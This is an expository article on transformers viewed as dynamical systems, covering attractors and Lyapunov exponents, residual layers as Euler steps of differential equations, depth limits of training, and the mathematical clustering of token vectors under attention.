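# Transformers as dynamical systems, and what this view says about drift, attractors and instability

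## What a dynamical system is, and the three ways a language model can be one

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. For a planet, the state is its position and velocity, and the rule comes from the law of gravitation. The mathematical theory of these systems is mostly about whether the state settles down or keeps moving in the long run, and how much that depends on where it started.

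A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Most use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer applies one layer after another, adds one word after another, and in a conversation gives one reply after another. Each of these repeated processes can be described as a dynamical system. Researchers have used this view to study why models get stuck repeating a sentence and why they drift from their instructions in long conversations. It is still unclear how often the mathematics has predicted such behavior rather than only naming it.

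### States, rules and the long run

Let the state be a single number x and the rule be x → x/2 + 1. Starting from 10, the next values are 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Starting from −6, they are −2, 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. A sequence of states like these is called a trajectory. Every trajectory of this rule approaches 2, because each step halves the distance to 2. The number 2 is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged.

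The rule x → x² − 1 sends 0 to −1 and −1 back to 0, so a system that starts at either value alternates between them forever. *Position* (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026), which argues for using dynamical systems theory in forecasting, calls this a k-cycle (here k is 2) and reserves "limit cycle" for systems in continuous time. Writers on language models tend to use "limit cycle" for both. Starting at 0.5 gives −0.75, −0.44, −0.81, −0.35 and so on, and within twelve steps the values are within a thousandth of −1 and 0 in turn. Starting at 2 gives 3, 8, 63 and then values that grow without bound.

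An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and return to after a small disturbance. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. For the cycle between 0 and −1, the basin contains nearly every number between −1.618 and 1.618. The exceptions are the numbers whose trajectories land exactly on another fixed point of x² − 1, at about −0.618, and stay there. A fixed point need not attract nearby trajectories. A trajectory that starts at −0.62, for example, moves away from this one and ends in the cycle.

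The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearby trajectories separate, as an average exponential rate per step. Under x → x/2 + 1, every gap halves at each step, so the exponent is ln(1/2), about −0.69. Under x → x² − 2, the starting points 0.5 and 0.501 reach 0.85 and −0.18 after ten steps. The gap grows from 0.001 to about 1, roughly doubling per step, and the exponent for almost every starting point between −2 and 2 is ln 2, about +0.69. Both trajectories stay between −2 and 2. Chaos requires a positive exponent in a bounded system, so x → 2x is not chaotic, because it has the same exponent but its trajectories grow without bound.

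Strictly, the exponent is a limit over infinitely many steps. For K steps, Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses the finite-time version

Λ = (1/K) · log σ_max(J_K · … · J_1),

where each J is the Jacobian of one step, the matrix that gives the response of every component of the next state to a small change in every component of the present one. The number σ_max is the largest factor by which the product of these matrices stretches any small displacement.

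Some rules involve chance. Suppose a system has two states, A and B, and at each step it leaves A with probability 0.001 and B with probability 0.003. It never stays in either state permanently, but if it is in A with probability 3/4 and in B with probability 1/4, those probabilities are the same after another step. A distribution that the rule leaves unchanged in this way is called stationary. A run of 100 steps that starts in A has about a 90 percent chance of never leaving it, so an observer who saw only those steps might well think A was permanent. A state in which a system stays for a very long time before leaving is called metastable.

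The distinction between autonomous and non-autonomous systems also matters a great deal for transformers. An autonomous system applies the same rule at every step, while a non-autonomous system's rule changes. For example, suppose a system alternates between x → x/2 + 1, whose fixed point is 2, and x → x/2 + 3, whose fixed point is 6. The state ends up moving between about 3.33 and 4.67, neither of which is a fixed point of either rule. Adding time to the state makes any such system formally autonomous. Durstewitz and colleagues warn that this tends to hide the failure of many non-autonomous systems to converge, because a state that includes the time can never recur.

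### The parts of a transformer

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has about 50,000 of them. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, writes this as

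X_{k+1} = X_k + F_k(X_k),

where X_k holds the vectors of all tokens at layer k. The vector that accumulates these additions for one token is its residual stream.

The update has two main parts. Attention comes first, and it is the only operation that makes the tokens depend on one another. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the vector with three learned matrices. It compares the query of token i with the key of token j by an inner product ⟨q_i, k_j⟩, and it gives token j the weight

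exp(β⟨q_i, k_j⟩) / Σ_m exp(β⟨q_i, k_m⟩).

The weights add up to one, and the result for token i is the weighted average of the values. The factor β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply attention favors similar tokens. For two tokens whose inner products differ by 1, β = 1 gives weights of 73 and 27 percent, while β = 5 gives 99.3 and 0.7 percent. Real layers compute several such averages in parallel, called heads. In models that generate text, the average for each token includes only that token and earlier ones.

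The second part, the feed-forward block, processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Normalization steps before or after these operations rescale the vectors to a standard size, so they lie on or near a sphere.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. Software divides the logits by the sampling temperature, turns them into probabilities with the same exponential formula and draws the next token. Two candidates whose logits differ by 1 have a 73 to 27 split at temperature 1 and a 99.3 to 0.7 split at temperature 0.2. The sampling temperature and β involve the same arithmetic but are independent settings, since β acts between tokens inside a layer and the sampling temperature affects only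 the final choice. At temperature zero the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Whatever the temperature, the software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, up to a maximum length called the context window.

Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so a new token never changes the vectors of earlier ones. The software can therefore store the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache and compute only those of the new token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics* (2026) proves that this cache is an exact internal state in the sense of systems theory, meaning that the old cache and the incoming token completely determine the new cache. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes the cache in the same way, as the model's memory.

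### Across layers, across tokens, across turns

During training, a model's weights are the state of a dynamical system, which Farid treats alongside the others. After training, the weights are fixed, and three kinds of step remain.

| Kind of step | State | Same rule at every step? | Random? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across layers | Vectors of all tokens at one layer | No, each layer has its own weights | No |
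| Across tokens | Text in the context window, or the cache with the newest token | Yes, as long as only the model writes | Yes, except at temperature zero |
| Across turns | The conversation so far, including who wrote what | Only if no outside party acts on it | Usually |

Across layers, the residual update has the form of an Euler step, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. But the number of steps is fixed and small (between 6 and about 100, according to Farid), so the vectors have no long run in which to settle, and concepts such as attractors and Lyapunov exponents apply only in finite-time versions. In *Chaos in reason*, a study of reasoning models, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call a path through the layers "vertical" and note that it is non-autonomous, meaning that the update rule changes from layer to layer. Layer 6 may therefore change a state that layer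 5 would leave unchanged.

The weights are the same at every step across tokens, but the difficulty is with the state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines a language model as a system whose state is the whole token sequence, which is discrete and grows by one token per step. Each new token comes either from the model or from outside, such as from a user's prompt, but not both, whereas in most engineering systems the outside input and the internal dynamics act together. With no outside input and a positive temperature, the system is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state.

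A text that only grows can never return to an earlier state, so, as Farid points out, any claim about a loop in generated text is about the most recent tokens. When a sentence repeats, the full context is longer each time and may give different probabilities. If the software instead drops the oldest token whenever the window is full and processes the remaining text afresh, the number of possible states is finite, and greedy decoding must eventually revisit a state and cycle from there on. This guarantee is of little practical use, because a window of 1,000 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10^4,699 states.

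Studies often track less than the full state. Jaca and colleagues write their update rule for all the vectors in the window, but then track only the newest token's vector at one layer, which they call the "horizontal" trajectory. This is reasonable to measure, but it is only part of the rule's input. Two runs could pass through the same vector and then diverge because their earlier text differs.

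Across turns, each step adds a whole message, which may take hundreds of token steps to write. The rule includes how the message enters the state. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) distinguishes appending the output to the previous text, replacing the previous text with it, and writing it into a dialog, where speaker roles determine whether the model treats a passage as an instruction or as its own earlier answer. In self-play, two instances of the same model talk to each other and no one else needs to intervene, so the pair can form a closed system with a single rule covering each full exchange. With a human user, the system is not closed, because the user's next message depends on things that the transcript does not contain.

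Researchers sometimes replace the conversation with a single number. *Drift No More?* (2025) deals with drift, the gradual movement of a model's behavior away from its instructions, goal or starting persona. It models the divergence D between a model and a reference policy as

D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t,

with a systematic part g, bounded noise η and the effect δ of corrections such as reminders. Set g to 1 − D/2, leave out noise and reminders, and the result is x → x/2 + 1 again, with an equilibrium at 2. A constant reminder of 0.5 lowers the equilibrium to 1. The equation can thus represent drift that levels off, but it can equally represent drift that grows without end, depending on g. It also assumes that D, possibly with the turn number, is enough to say how D will change, and two very different conversations can share the same D.

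### What carries over, and what counts as an attractor

A theorem about one kind of step doesn't establish anything about another kind without an argument connecting the two. For example, a proof that token vectors draw together as they pass through the layers, an effect known as clustering, doesn't show that the model will write monotonous text. Sampling keeps only the identity of one token from the last layer's output, and that token enters the first layer as a new vector. The cached keys and values do carry information from one pass to the next, so it may be possible to argue from clustering to monotonous text through the cache, but the proof about layers doesn't supply that argument.

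Farid's survey of about 200 papers shows that the evidence is uneven. It sorts fifteen concepts by kind of step and marks each entry as proved in a model, measured in trained networks or conjectured. Farid marks fixed points across layers as proved for simplified attention, and fixed points across tokens as measured, where they appear as a single repeating token. Farid found no study of limit cycles across layers, and marks basins across tokens (which prompts lead into a loop and which don't) as conjectured.

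"Attractor" is the most confusing term, because it has a strict meaning and a loose one. Durstewitz and colleagues define an attractor as a closed set that meets three conditions: trajectories never leave it, every trajectory that starts in some open region around it approaches it as time goes to infinity, and it contains no smaller set with the same properties. *Finite-Time Chaos Diagnostics and Noise-Induced Basin Merging in a Two-Dimensional Map* (2026) gives a similar definition, with a "trapping region" around the set.

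Mathematicians have defined attractors in different ways. In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) compared several definitions, found them too restrictive and dropped the requirement of stability. Milnor requires only that a randomly chosen starting point have some chance of being drawn to the set, and that no smaller closed set within it attract almost all the same starting points. Under the rule x → x² − 2, the interval from −2 to 2 is an attractor by this definition, because almost every trajectory that starts there eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point of the interval. It is not an attractor under the stricter definitions, which require the set to draw in a region around it. A trajectory that starts at 2.01, just outside the interval, has passed 24 after five steps. All these definitions concern what happens in the limit of infinitely many steps.

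The loose use of "attractor" requires only an end state that recurs. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) uses the phrase "attractor-like basins", which it calls an analogy, because the final messages of 20-turn debates fall into a separate region for each model. The phrase is fair because the end states recur from many starting points, but twenty turns cannot distinguish an attractor from a metastable state. Durstewitz and colleagues hold that a transient trajectory carries no information about an attractor's geometry, and they report that researchers in their field commonly simulate 1,000 steps or more and discard the beginning. A more direct test is to disturb the system and see whether it comes back. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* proposes testing dialog this way, by injecting neutral or adversarial text at different moments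 and observing whether the conversation returns to where it was heading.

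## Layers as steps of a differential equation

A differential equation gives the velocity of a state at every moment. In dx/dt = f(x, θ(t)), the velocity f depends on the state x and on parameters θ, which may change with time. Over a short time h the velocity hardly changes, so

x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h · f(x(t), θ(t)).

This approximation is Euler's method. Set h = 1, write x_n and θ_n for the values at time n, and the result is

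x_{n+1} = x_n + f(x_n, θ_n).

That is the residual update of a transformer, where x_n is the token vectors at layer n and θ_n is the layer's weights. Depth corresponds to time in the differential equation.

The rule x → x/2 + 1 from the previous section is also an Euler step of size 1 for the equation dx/dt = 1 − x/2. Starting from 10, the exact solution reaches about 6.85 at time 1. One Euler step of size 1 gives 6, two steps of size 1/2 give 6.5, four steps give 6.69 and ten give 6.79. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error.

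A network of N layers can be read as a step-by-step solution of a differential equation in two ways. If every step has size 1, a deeper network covers a longer time. If every step has size 1/N, the total time is always 1, and a deeper network follows the same motion in smaller steps. Most theorems assume the second reading, which requires a factor of 1/N in front of each update. A standard transformer has no such factor, although training can make the updates small.

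The idea came from image recognition, where networks with residual updates became standard in 2016. Weinan E, and separately Haber and Ruthotto, connected them with differential equations in 2017. In *A Flow Model of Neural Networks* (2017), Li and Shi derived a residual network from Euler's method and stated that the match requires small updates and weights that change slowly from one block to the next. In 2018 Chen and colleagues started from the differential equation instead and introduced the neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. It has no separate layers, because a network supplies the velocity and a numerical solver computes the output.

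### Attention and feed-forward blocks as two parts of one equation

Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, covered both parts of a transformer layer by treating each token's vector as the position of a particle. The velocity of particle i is a sum,

dx_i/dt = F(x_i, [x_1, …, x_n], t) + G(x_i, t),

where F depends on all the particles and G on particle i alone. Attention corresponds to F and the feed-forward block to G. Numerical analysts often solve such equations by splitting them. They take a step with F only, and from the point they reach they take a step with G only. This procedure, the Lie–Trotter scheme, has the same order of operations as a transformer layer.

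The Strang–Marchuk scheme takes half a step with G, a full step with F and another half step with G, which reduces the error in a single step of size γ from order γ² to order γ³. Lu and colleagues built a transformer on this pattern, called Macaron Net, by placing attention between two feed-forward blocks. It performed better than the standard transformer with the same number of parameters.

Better numerical accuracy is a doubtful explanation for Macaron Net's gain. In a stack of Strang–Marchuk steps, the last half step of one layer and the first half step of the next together amount to about one full step, so the sequence is the same as in the standard transformer except at the two ends of the stack. Macaron Net also learns its own weights, so there is no fixed equation that it solves more accurately than the standard transformer does.

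*A Mathematical Explanation of Transformers* (2025) extends the splitting to normalization, with one substep for each component of the architecture. It uses a sequential scheme partly because parallel splitting, though possible, would not reproduce the standard transformer. The correspondence is therefore fitted to an existing design. Any residual update can be written as an Euler step, whatever the weights are, so the form alone can't be used to predict anything about a trained model. Such predictions require the network to stay close to the solution of the equation.

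### How far a network can be from its equation

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, worked out how close it stays. They start from the update x_{n+1} = x_n + (1/N) f(x_n, θ_n) and construct an equation dx/ds = φ(x, s), with s running from 0 to 1, whose velocity agrees with the network at every layer. Between layers they have to fill in the velocity, for example by interpolating the weights or the updates. If φ is smooth, the distance between the network's state at any layer and the solution is at most

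(e^L − 1) C_N / (2NL).

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of φ, so the velocities at two states a distance d apart differ by at most L·d. C_N is the largest size of the state's acceleration, ∂φ/∂s + (∂φ/∂x)φ. Euler's method treats the velocity as constant during each step, so acceleration causes an error of at most C_N/(2N²) per step, or C_N/(2N) summed over N steps. The remaining factor, (e^L − 1)/L, allows for later layers amplifying earlier errors.

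The error bound has N in its denominator, but it shrinks with depth only if C_N grows more slowly than N. C_N includes the rate at which the velocity changes with depth, which is roughly N times the difference between f(x, θ_{n+1}) and f(x, θ_n). If neighboring layers differ by an amount of order 1/N, C_N stays bounded and the error bound shrinks like 1/N. If they differ by a fixed amount however deep the network is, C_N grows in proportion to N and the bound doesn't shrink.

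Sander and colleagues give an example in which x is a number that starts at 0, the weights alternate as θ_n = (−1)^n, and f = θ². Each of the N layers adds 1/N, so the network adds 1 in total. In the interpolated equation, the weight moves steadily between 1 and −1, so the velocity θ² repeatedly falls to 0 and rises back to 1. The average of θ² for θ between −1 and 1 is 1/3, so the equation adds only 1/3. The gap of 2/3 does not shrink as the number of layers grows.

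Interpolating the updates instead of the weights would fix this example, because every update is 1 and so the velocity would be 1 throughout. But that method fails in other cases. With f = n at layer n, Sander and colleagues find a gap of 1/2 at every depth. No single differential equation corresponds to a trained network, so any claim about its continuous version depends on how one interpolates between its layers.

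A residual network can also represent maps that the differential equation cannot. If the velocity is Lipschitz, exactly one solution passes through each state at each time, so different solutions never meet. On a line, this means they keep their order, so no such equation can send 1 to −1 and −1 to 1. A single residual layer with f(x) = −2x does this, since x − 2x = −x. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer residual networks on two simple functions of opposite sign. The trajectories were smooth and separate for one function, but jagged and crossing for the other.

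A residual layer also preserves the order of points on a line if its updates at any two points differ by less than the distance between them, so crossing requires a large step. The restriction is weaker in more dimensions. In a plane, for example, half a turn takes 1 to −1 without any collision. A transformer's state consists of all the token vectors together, so even in the continuous version the paths of two individual tokens may cross, although two different complete states cannot meet.

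### Proofs that a limit exists

The simplest way to make neighboring layers similar is to give every layer the same weights. Avelin and Nyström (2019) proved in *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with Constant Weights* that training such a network converges to training a neural ODE as the depth N grows, with an error of order 1/N. Their proof uses a continuous approximation of gradient descent and a penalty on large weights.

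Sander and colleagues proved a theorem for layers with separate weights, but it covers only linear layers, f(x, θ) = θx, and so excludes attention. They assume that the loss is already small at the start, that every initial weight matrix has norm at most 1/4, and that neighboring matrices start within a distance of order 1/N. Under continuous gradient descent, neighboring matrices then stay that close throughout training, because similar layers receive similar gradients. As N grows, the weights approach a smooth function of depth. The theorem shows only that training preserves smoothness already present at the start.

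In practice, engineers draw the initial weights of each layer independently at random, so neighbors start out unrelated. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, showed that a limit can exist even so. While the state passes through a short stretch of a very deep network it hardly moves, but it receives many different updates, and their random differences largely cancel. The limiting equation, which Chizat calls the Neural Mean ODE, takes as its velocity the average update over the distribution of weights at each depth. What varies smoothly is this distribution, while individual weights may jump. With N layers and M units per layer (neurons or attention heads), and updates scaled by 1/(NM), the error after a fixed number of training steps is of order

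1/N + 1/√(NM).

The first term is the usual Euler error and the second is a sampling error, like that of an opinion poll with NM respondents.

Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, extended this kind of result to attention and AdamW, the training algorithm behind most large language models. For H heads per layer, their error is of order 1/N + 1/(N^{1/3} H^{1/2}), with constants that do not depend on the number of tokens. Unlike a model that generates text, their transformer has no feed-forward blocks or normalization, only attention, and every token can attend to later ones. They note that earlier work that scaled by 1/√N instead of 1/N arrived at stochastic differential equations, in which randomness remains in the limit.

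### Do the weights of trained transformers vary smoothly?

*Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the theory of transformer training as largely open, and lists the structure of the best depth-dependent weights θ(t) among the key questions. *DOCS* (2025) gives a partial answer by comparing weight matrices across the layers of several language models, using the similarity index it is named after. In Google's gemma-2-27b-it, adjacent layers are more similar than distant ones, and similarity declines with distance until it rises again between the first and last layers. This shows a trend with depth, but the theorems need a stronger condition, that the weights of adjacent layers differ only by order 1/N.

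In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) looked at the direction that each weight matrix amplifies most, its leading singular vector. They computed the cosine between these directions in adjacent layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and random directions would give about 0.01. They compared input directions for matrices that read from the residual stream and output directions for matrices that write to it.

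| Matrix | Average cosine between adjacent layers |
| --- | --- |
| Attention output | 0.89 |
| Query | 0.82 |
| Feed-forward gate | 0.80 |
| Key | 0.77 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.70 |
| Feed-forward input ("up") | 0.61 |
| Value | 0.13 |

A cosine of 0.82 is an angle of about 35 degrees, which is far from random but not a small step. Experiments with small networks support an explanation close to the intuition behind the linear theorem, in which residual connections give adjacent layers similar gradients from the first training step and nonlinear operations then keep the layers from rotating away from one another. But the leading direction is only one of thousands. In a 16-layer test network where its cosine reached 0.96, the average cosine over all directions, weighted by their strength, was only 0.25.

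Individual weights look much less smooth. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) took the differences between the weights of successive layers in SmolLM2-135M, a small 30-layer model, and correlated each difference with the next. Smooth weights would give a correlation near +1, but the measured value was about −0.50 for all seven types of matrix. Wietrzykowski reads this as an oscillation, with each layer partly undoing the one before. A simpler reading is that the weights of different layers are unrelated. If they were independent random numbers of equal variance, the correlation would be exactly −1/2, because W₂ appears in both W₂ − W₁ and W₃ − W₂ with opposite signs.

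Wietrzykowski also replaced single layers with the average of their two neighbors, which should do little harm if weights vary smoothly from layer to layer. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, fell by 0.6 percent when layer 17 was replaced and rose by 6 percent for layer 12, but rose by more than 63,000 percent for layer 11. The test text was only ten sentences, but an effect that large is very unlikely to be due to the choice of sentences. The harmless replacements are weaker evidence for smoothness than they seem, because a layer that contributes little can be replaced with almost anything without much effect.

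Smooth weights are not needed if the updates average out, and *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that they do. In the Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and OPT model families, the typical change per middle layer shrinks roughly as 1/N, as in the theorems. But successive updates point in nearly unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path they would be almost parallel. In a fit to the losses of about 200 models, the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as N^{−1.2 ± 0.3}, close to 1/N.

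To interpret that exponent, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network had the same weights in every layer, and so followed a smooth path, the small networks' loss fell as about 1/N³ once training had converged. When its layers had independent weights, the loss fell as 1/N. They conclude that most layers of a language model act as an ensemble, making similar corrections whose errors partly cancel. The evidence is only suggestive, because incomplete training also produced 1/N in the smooth case, the small networks had no attention, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot exclude other mechanisms.

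Their account is compatible with Chizat's. Suppose each update consists of a small shared motion and a larger independent error, both of order 1/N. Successive updates will then look almost unrelated, but over N layers the shared parts add up to a fixed amount, while the errors add up to only about 1/√N. The squared error therefore falls as 1/N, as the loss does. If this is right, trained transformers may well have a continuous limit, given by the averaged equation rather than one that passes through the weights of every layer.

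### What numerical analysis has contributed in practice

If layers are Euler steps, a better solver might make a better layer. Li, Du and colleagues (2022) tried Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the velocity F several times per step, in *ODE Transformer*. Their second-order block computes F₁ = F(x) and F₂ = F(x + F₁) with the same weights, then adds their average to x. They tested it on English–German translation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Layer counts refer to the encoder, which reads the source sentence.

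| Block | BLEU, 6 layers | BLEU, 24 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard residual | 27.89 | 29.43 |
| Second-order Runge–Kutta | 28.67 | 29.85 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 29.03 | 29.80 |
| Second-order with learned coefficients | 28.89 | 30.29 |

The standard Runge–Kutta blocks gained 0.8 to 1.1 points with 6 layers and about 0.4 with 24. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in the deeper model to the fixed coefficients, which weaken the gradients in deep stacks. They recovered most of the gain by letting the model learn the coefficients, but the block is then no longer a standard Runge–Kutta method. The extra evaluations also require more computation. A 6-layer encoder with fourth-order blocks evaluates its layers 24 times, as often as the plain 24-layer encoder, and it gets about three quarters of the benefit of the added depth with half the parameters. Efficient reuse of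 weights explains this result at least as well as a more accurate solution to an equation does.

The same reasoning suggests a way to train with less computation, since a coarse solution of an equation is a good starting point for finding a finer one. Lauga, Chaumette and colleagues (2025), in *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers*, split a 12-layer model into two 6-layer models, one with the odd layers and one with the even. Early in training, they trained these smaller models and copied the results back into the full model. The full model reached the same training loss with 44 percent fewer arithmetic operations, averaged over six runs. It had only 22 million parameters, and they used plain stochastic gradient descent, which they acknowledge is not the preferred method for language models. They did not test the finished models on other tasks.

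The way Lauga and colleagues updated neighboring layers bears on smoothness. Numerical practice would be to copy each trained layer directly onto its neighbor. They expected this to destroy too much information in a network of a dozen layers, where earlier work had thousands, so they moved each neighbor only a quarter of the way toward the trained layer.

Training normally stores the state at every layer. Sander and colleagues tried to save memory by running the network backward instead. If the steps are small, subtracting the update computed at x_{n+1} from x_{n+1} approximately recovers x_n. As the theory predicted, the method failed on a standard 101-layer image network but worked on much deeper networks that they had first trained with the same weights in every layer.

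Transformers can also be designed so that their weights vary smoothly across layers. *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025) describes language models whose weights are functions of a continuous layer index, with performance comparable to GPT models in several settings. Models with smooth weights can therefore perform well, even if ordinary training doesn't produce such weights.

### Inferences about a model with 30 to 100 layers

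The error bounds are loose at realistic depths. Even if a 32-layer model had smooth weights and a Lipschitz constant of 5, the bound of Sander and colleagues would be about 0.46 · C_N, which an acceleration of a few units would make useless. For the averaged equation, Chizat's bound for feed-forward blocks includes the vector dimension D and has a sampling error of order √(D/(NM)). When M is about as large as D, this is 1/√N, or 0.18 for 32 layers and 0.10 for 100, compared with Euler errors of 0.03 and 0.01. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the unknown constants depend on the length of training, but they indicate that random differences between layers matter more than step size.

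It is therefore reasonable to describe the average motion through the middle layers with a continuous equation, and to expect a deeper model of the same family to spread a similar motion over more layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports this stretching in transformers of different depths trained on the same synthetic data, provided they had enough layers for the task. The first and last layers need separate treatment because Liu and colleagues found that they change the state greatly in models of every depth. We cannot assume that properties that depend on exact paths, such as reversibility or the rule that paths never cross, hold unless someone has checked the layers in question.

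A proof that token vectors converge as time goes to infinity may not describe a trained model, which covers only a finite time. If updates shrink as 1/N, where N is the number of layers, a 96-layer model covers about the same total time as a 24-layer one, in smaller steps. Whether the model gets close to the end state of its equation depends on how fast its vectors move in that time.

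## Tokens as interacting particles that cluster

Mathematicians have worked out where attention alone would move the token vectors if the number of layers were unlimited. The simplest model keeps only attention and normalization, and treats each token as a particle on a sphere and depth as time. In this model, all the tokens converge to a single point.

### Attention as motion on a sphere

Suppose n tokens have vectors x_1, …, x_n with d components each and length 1, so that every token is a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. For token i, attention computes the weighted average

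A_i = (1/Z_i) Σ_j e^{β⟨x_i, x_j⟩} x_j, with Z_i = Σ_k e^{β⟨x_i, x_k⟩}.

Both sums run over all n tokens, including token i. Because the vectors have length 1, the inner product ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ is the cosine of the angle between tokens i and j. As before, β is the inverse temperature.

A residual layer with a small step h moves x_i to x_i + hA_i, which usually no longer has length 1. Its length is about 1 + h⟨x_i, A_i⟩, and dividing by this length gives approximately x_i + h(A_i − ⟨x_i, A_i⟩x_i). As h shrinks, the update becomes the differential equation

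dx_i/dt = P_{x_i}(A_i), where P_x(y) = y − ⟨x, y⟩x.

The projection P_x removes the part of y that points along x, which would only change the length of x. Each token therefore slides along the surface toward the weighted average of all tokens. For example, if two tokens are at a right angle and β = 1, each gives the other a weight of 27 percent, and the angle between them closes at 0.54 radians per unit of time. With β = 5, the weight drops to 0.7 percent and the speed drops to 0.013.

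*A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory of clustering on this equation. It sets the query, key and value matrices Q, K and V at every layer to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The model has one attention head and no feed-forward blocks, and every token attends to every other.

Normalization in real transformers also multiplies each component by a learned number, which they set to 1. They justify this by pointing to ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that reuses the same weights in every layer, where the learned numbers are almost equal (mean 0.44, standard deviation 0.008).

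### An energy that only rises

A variant of the equation replaces Z_i with n. The literature calls it unnormalized self-attention, but this refers to the weights, and the vectors still have length 1. The variant is easier to analyze because the tokens always move in the direction in which one quantity, the interaction energy, rises fastest:

E = (1/(2βn²)) Σ_i Σ_j e^{β⟨x_i, x_j⟩}.

Two tokens contribute more to E the closer they are, so E is largest when all tokens coincide. (In physics, energy usually falls in such systems. The sign here is only a convention.) Along any trajectory of the variant,

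dE/dt = (1/n) Σ_i |dx_i/dt|².

In the original equation, each term of this sum has an extra positive factor, Z_i/n, which lies between e^{−β} and e^{β}. In both versions, E rises as long as any token moves. This rules out limit cycles, because a cycle would have to return to a state with lower energy.

### One cluster from almost every start

The main theorem covers both versions, for any number of tokens, any β ≥ 0 and any dimension d ≥ 3. From almost every starting arrangement, the distance between any two tokens tends to zero as time goes to infinity. "Almost every" means the exceptions have zero volume, so a random start has zero probability of being an exception.

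Some starting arrangements never merge into a single cluster. Two tokens at exactly opposite points never move, because each pulls the other straight through the sphere, with no sideways component. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a less obvious example on the circle in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*. Out of 100 tokens, 2 are at the top, 49 are slightly to the left of the bottom and 49 are equally far to the right. The two lower groups merge, but the sideways pulls on the top tokens cancel by symmetry, so two opposite clusters remain forever.

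The theorem comes from research on how groups of agents reach agreement. Markdahl, Thunberg and Gonçalves proved a general result for spheres in 2017, and Criscitiello and colleagues refined it in *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions* (2024). Geshkovski and colleagues first proved clustering only for β below a multiple of 1/n or above a multiple of n², and learned of the general result after releasing their first version.

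The first of the proof's three steps shows that every trajectory converges to a stationary point, a state in which no token moves. Rising energy alone doesn't guarantee this, because a trajectory could in principle fail to converge even as its energy approached a limit. But E is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point, and a theorem by Łojasiewicz rules out this possibility for analytic functions.

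The second step deals with the stationary points that are not fully clustered, such as tokens at the corners of a regular polygon. One has to show that each of them has an escape direction, a small displacement of the tokens that raises the energy. The trick is to nudge all tokens toward the same point w of the sphere. For one particular w the energy may fall, so the proof considers several. Write s_ij for ⟨x_i, x_j⟩. With identity weights, it follows from a formula of Chen and colleagues that the second derivatives of E for d perpendicular choices of w add up to at least

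(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j e^{βs_ij} (1 − s_ij)(d − 2 − s_ij).

Since s_ij is at most 1, no term is negative when d ≥ 3, and a term is zero only if the two tokens coincide. The sum is therefore positive unless all tokens coincide, so at least one w must raise the energy. On the circle, where d = 2, the last factor is −s_ij, so pairs less than 90 degrees apart contribute negative terms and the argument fails.

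A saddle is a stationary point with an escape direction. The last step uses the center-stable manifold theorem, which implies that the set of starting states whose trajectories end at saddles has zero volume. Trajectories from all other starting states end in full clustering.

The set of all fully clustered states is an attractor across layers, even by the strict definition in the first section, and its basin is almost the entire state space. A single clustered state is not an attractor, because if a disturbance scatters the tokens slightly, they gather again but possibly at a different point.

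### Tokens that start in one hemisphere

The theorem says nothing about speed. Geshkovski and colleagues proved a rate for the case in which all tokens start in one open hemisphere, meaning that some direction w satisfies ⟨x_i, w⟩ > 0 for every i. Consider the token closest to the edge of the hemisphere. The others are at least as far from the edge, so their pull cannot move it outward. No token ever leaves the hemisphere, the group contracts, and

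|x_i(t) − x*| ≤ C e^{−λt},

where x* is the point at which the tokens meet and C and λ are positive constants.

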